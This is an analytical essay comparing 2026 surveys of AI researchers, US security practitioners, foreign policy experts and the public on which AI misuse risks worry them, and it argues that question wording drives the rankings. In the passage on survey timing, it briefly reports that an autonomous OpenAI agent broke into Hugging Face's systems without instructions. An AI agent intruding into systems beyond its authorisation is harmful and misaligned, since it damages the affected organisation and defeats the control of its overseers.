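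Forecasters of biological risks can also make their forecasts conditional on experimental results, such as those from a virology test or a trial with novices, but forecasts about coups have nothing as well established to depend on. Where authoritarian rulers already use AI, a yes-or-no forecast would be pointless. It would be more useful to estimate how much difference AI makes, which calls for studies like the one on Chinese protests.

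The existing forecasts come from small groups or cover different questions. As of October 2025, only 36 people had contributed to Metaculus's forecast of how much democracy there will be five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Bright Line Watch surveys a much larger panel of political scientists, but about American democracy in general. CFR's respondents used sliders and multiple-choice answers, so they gave no probabilities of a coup or a dictatorship.

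Forecasts on more specific questions would help, such as whether a government will, by 2035, use armed autonomous systems against protesters after human forces have refused orders to attack them. Such an event would be easier to verify than a change in an index score, and it would test the claim that AI can replace people who refuse such orders. Separate forecasts for each of the eight democracies would also show whether LEAP's experts see a general danger from AI or are mostly worried about one or two countries.

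## 2026: how the ranking changes with who is asked

American foreign policy experts counted democratic backsliding among their top concerns about AI in 2026. The Delphi panel had most often chosen weapons and cyberattacks, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had been most concerned about false information. These groups have different expertise, but they also answered different questions, and either could explain why their concerns differ. Three surveys published in 2026 and polls of the public help separate the two explanations.

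### The greatest worry of AI researchers

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of the 4,260 survey respondents, more than three quarters were at universities, and 3,718 answered this question. Only 7.6% of the researchers invited took part.

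The paper appeared in March 2026, but the replies date from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Tech Brew points out that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how researchers see the systems of 2026.

| Category | Share of respondents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
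| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | Unemployment and the replacement of workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | Use of AI to influence or control people |
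| Security | 1.2% | Security risks that AI creates or exposes |
| Fraud | 0.9% | Scams and deception |

The first two shares differ by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so their order means little.

People answered in their own words, so the percentages depend on how the team sorted the replies. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in an article for Responsible AI UK that the team tried automated methods but found that reading and coding the replies by hand captured more of the issues. Karanam accepts that this made the categories partly a matter of judgement. Each reply could receive up to three codes from a list of 50. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average reply received roughly 1.4 codes.

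The difference between "malicious use" and "misuse" is intent. A criminal who writes phishing messages with a chatbot is engaged in malicious use, while an honest employer who relies on one to choose between job applicants might be misusing it. But many replies were too short to sort this way. Karanam acknowledges that few respondents described a specific case, so it was often unclear whom they had in mind or whether they meant deliberate harm. For example, one respondent whose reply the team coded as misuse called AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds like a worry about bad intentions.

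The share of respondents worried about deliberate harm is therefore between 10.6% (malicious use alone) and 20.5% (both categories). Some of the replies about misinformation, manipulation and fraud would raise that share. Authoritarian control has no category of its own. The nearest are privacy (4.0%) and the concentration of power in a few dominant actors (3.9%), and the team's example of the latter is about companies.

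### What the other 97% think about existential risk

The article for Responsible AI UK goes too far when it answers the question in its title, whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, with "Our survey suggests not". Each respondent named one main worry, so the survey shows only that about 97% did not put existential risk first. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction might still name job losses, because they seem more certain and will come sooner. In the 2023 survey, about half of the AI researchers asked gave at least a 10% chance to a loss of control that ends in extinction or something similar. That result is compatible with only 3% naming existential risk as their greatest worry.

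The London survey shows how much people leave out when they can name only one thing. When the same researchers chose concerns from a list, 59% chose cybercrime, according to Tech Brew. In the open replies, the two closest categories, security and fraud, had a combined share of at most 2.1%. Some people who fear cybercrime will have been counted under malicious use instead, but that category had only 10.6% in total. The list raised the share for misinformation about ninefold, to 77%, and may have raised the share for cybercrime much more. There is therefore no standard factor for converting the 3.4% into the share of researchers concerned about existential risk.

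The ranking also depends on how broad the categories are. With 50 categories, the average share is 2.7%, and existential risk is slightly above that. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, although losing control of advanced AI is the best-known route to an existential catastrophe. Together, the two categories cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents, depending on how many replies received both codes. At the upper end, they would rank about level with jobs.

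O'Donovan and colleagues word the finding more carefully, saying that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Karanam also warns that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because control was a separate category. Neither point changes the main result that researchers' first thoughts in 2024 were mostly about how people use AI. Nearly a quarter of the replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

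The 3.4% is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophic misuse. The example reply for existential risk is about "rogue AI taking over", but a fear that terrorists will make a virus with AI would fit at least as well under malicious use. The survey doesn't distinguish respondents who had such an attack in mind from those who were thinking of spam.

### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Most (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former senior officials of the National Security Council. Respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

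Respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. The most common choices were:

| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

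The wording helps explain the first result. People who work on national security spend much of their time thinking about adversaries, and this option had "adversarial" in its name. It also combined biological and cyber weapons, so people who fear hackers and people who fear an engineered virus would both have chosen it. The 72% therefore doesn't show which weapon worries practitioners more.

Follow-up questions give some evidence, but only from respondents who chose to answer sections in their own field. In the cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, 52% rated the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws a critical risk. Only 35% said the same of AI-assisted social engineering, in which attackers deceive people instead of breaking into computers. LEAP respondents expected deception to drive cybercrime losses, but LEAP's question was mainly about fraud, so the two results are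 compatible.

About 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33% (about eight people) thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a speaker at the launch event who said that 70% believed AI already increases the risk, but that figure is the total for both answers.

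Those eight also didn't necessarily agree on how large the risk is. Someone can believe that AI "meaningfully increases" it and still put the yearly chance of an epidemic well below 1%. In written comments, some respondents considered AI-designed pathogens alarming, while others thought that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen would remain the main difficulty. Biosecurity specialists disagree about design tools in much the same way.

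On disinformation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how far hostile information campaigns threaten the decisions of national leaders, a danger that election researchers rarely study. 51% of respondents rated the threat high or critical. Respondents worried about influence campaigns that AI adapts faster than anyone can counter, and about fake intelligence reports that mislead officials during a crisis. Evidence that deepfakes have changed few votes does little to settle this concern, because deceiving a handful of officials at the wrong moment could be enough to distort a leader's decision.

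Misuse no longer ranked first when the questions became more specific. When asked about AI in the military, the same practitioners worried most that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, and 62% put this in their top three. On nuclear weapons, 62% chose mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI, and 62% also chose people's tendency to trust machines under time pressure. The outcome they feared most was an accidental nuclear war.

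### How the Institute found its respondents

The Institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. It offered $150 for completing the survey, and about a third of those invited completed it. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and the Institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was meant to prevent a bias in either direction. But a larger sample doesn't correct that kind of bias, since a thousand people from the same networks would probably lean the same way as a hundred.

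Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more cautious. They note that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, which may have favoured the options near the top.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. The nonprofit has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so it has an interest in showing that officials take the dangers of AI seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. If the partnership did affect the survey, it seems more likely to have affected the questions about losing control of AI than the threat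 ranking, where the option closest to loss of control came well behind misuse. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and one of them, Bridget Williams, also worked on the 2025 epidemic forecasts.

The survey's timing may have mattered more. According to Mauro's account of the launch event, the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. It closed shortly before the public learned that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Respondents had therefore heard a lot about AI's usefulness for hacking, but not about this example of an AI system doing it without instructions. Had they been surveyed a month later, they might have been more concerned about loss of control.

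### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations opened its survey on the same day, 30 April 2026, and closed it on 16 June. Brandt and Segal recruited respondents by email from the Council's individual and corporate members and from a network of similar institutes in other countries. Among those who gave personal details, 41% were 65 or older. Most (73%) considered themselves familiar with international relations or global governance, but only 39% with technical developments in AI.

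The headline figure of about 350 experts overstates how many people answered the question closest to misuse, which asked where slow institutions will cause instability. That question was in the third section, and 119 of the 362 respondents completed only the first two, so at most 243 answered it. Brandt and Segal publish no percentages for the top concerns, which were job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture.

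Backsliding is the only one of the question's four named options that clearly involves misuse, because CFR's questionnaire attributes it to "AI-enabled surveillance or disinformation". A company could capture its regulators through lawful lobbying, without using AI to harm anyone, though weak regulators might make misuse more likely later by letting companies release dangerous systems.

None of the options mentioned biological weapons or cyberattacks. Respondents could write in another answer, but few people do when a listed option seems reasonable. The question was also about institutions such as courts and regulators, so an engineered virus would be an odd reply. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents expressed concern about cyberattacks as one of several ways military AI could make a war between great powers more likely. The result therefore doesn't show that foreign policy experts fear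 backsliding more than weapons.

### Experts and the public

The London team repeated some questions from earlier surveys of the British public, which allows a comparison on the same wording. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers and the public share concerns about disinformation, the use of data and cybercrime. Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, gives some of the figures:

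| View | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI worsens misinformation | 77% | 68% |
| Concerned that companies use personal data without consent | 65% | 71% |
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | 13% |

The two groups differ by 41 percentage points on the overall balance of benefits and risks, but by only 6 to 9 points on the two specific harms. Researchers therefore seem more optimistic mostly because they expect larger benefits, and much less because they dismiss the harms. They were somewhat more concerned than the public about misinformation and somewhat less concerned about data. Nationality could explain part of these small gaps, because the researchers worked in more than 90 countries and the public sample was entirely British.

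An American comparison shows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) is based on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults and a separate survey of AI experts. eWeek reports that there were 1,013 experts, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes them as US residents who had written AI publications.

Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Yet both groups doubted that regulation would go far enough, and Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* lists scepticism about AI's role in news and elections among the views they shared. On elections, the experts were not much more hopeful than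 the public, although people who make a living from AI might be expected to play down its harms.

Pew's question about excitement and concern doesn't show which misuse worries people most. Someone could be concerned about daily life with AI because of deepfakes, unemployment or a dislike of talking to machines. Other polls suggest that much of this concern is about jobs. Desmarais (2026), in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people in Britain, most of whom worried that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that public concern centres on jobs, privacy and loss of control.

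The public's ranking changes with the question too. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* describes a 2023 study in which 122 Germans judged many possible effects of AI. Cybersecurity was the most critical concern when the researchers considered both how risky and how likely people thought each effect was. Respondents thought threats to careers were unlikely, although jobs dominate many other polls. The study was small, and opinions about jobs may have changed since then because it took place early in the spread of chatbots.

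### People or questions?

| Group | Type of question | Top-ranked misuse concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Rate eleven scenarios | False information: 86% substantially or extremely concerned |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Name one worry | Malicious use: 11% |
| The same researchers | Choose concerns from a list | Misinformation: 77% |
| British public | Questions matching the researchers' list | Misinformation: 68%, just below data use without consent at 71% |
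| German public, 2023 | Judge risk and likelihood | Cybersecurity |
| Specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Choose three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks: 27% |
| US national security practitioners, 2026 | Rank three threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse: 72% |
| Foreign policy experts, 2026 | Say where slow institutions will cause instability | Democratic backsliding: no share published |

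The London survey is the best test of whether the type of question or the group asked matters more, because researchers answered two types of question and the public answered one of them. The researchers' figure for misinformation was 68 percentage points higher when they were given a list than when they were asked an open question. With similar wording, the public's figure was 9 points lower than the researchers'. For this concern, the type of question mattered far more than who answered it.

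The question each group was asked probably also explains most of the difference between the foreign policy experts' answers and the security practitioners'. Both groups were largely Americans interested in policy, and they answered during the same weeks, but one was asked about threats to national security and the other about the failures of courts and regulators.

The practitioners and the Delphi panel are more alike than they appear from the shares that chose weapons, 72% and 27%. Both groups chose three concerns and put weapons first. The Delphi panel had 24 risks to choose from, and up to 48% of its members chose weapons or the overlapping category of dangerous capabilities, so combining the two categories could have closed almost half of the gap. The rest may reflect the practitioners' jobs, the focus on national security, or both.

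The contrast between security practitioners and AI researchers is harder to explain. In 2023, 73% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups making powerful tools, almost the same as the 72% of practitioners who chose adversarial misuse. But the researchers could give every scenario a high rating, whereas the practitioners could choose only three threats. The practitioners therefore probably give weapons a higher priority, and their work is a plausible reason. Measuring the effect of their work would require a group of AI researchers to rank the same threats.

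When everyone answers the same question, clear differences between people appear mostly in their views on what AI will become. Among the Council's respondents, 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. The ages of a panel's members and their expectations about AI can therefore affect the panel's view of concentrated power or extinction, even if its members agree about fraud and fake videos.
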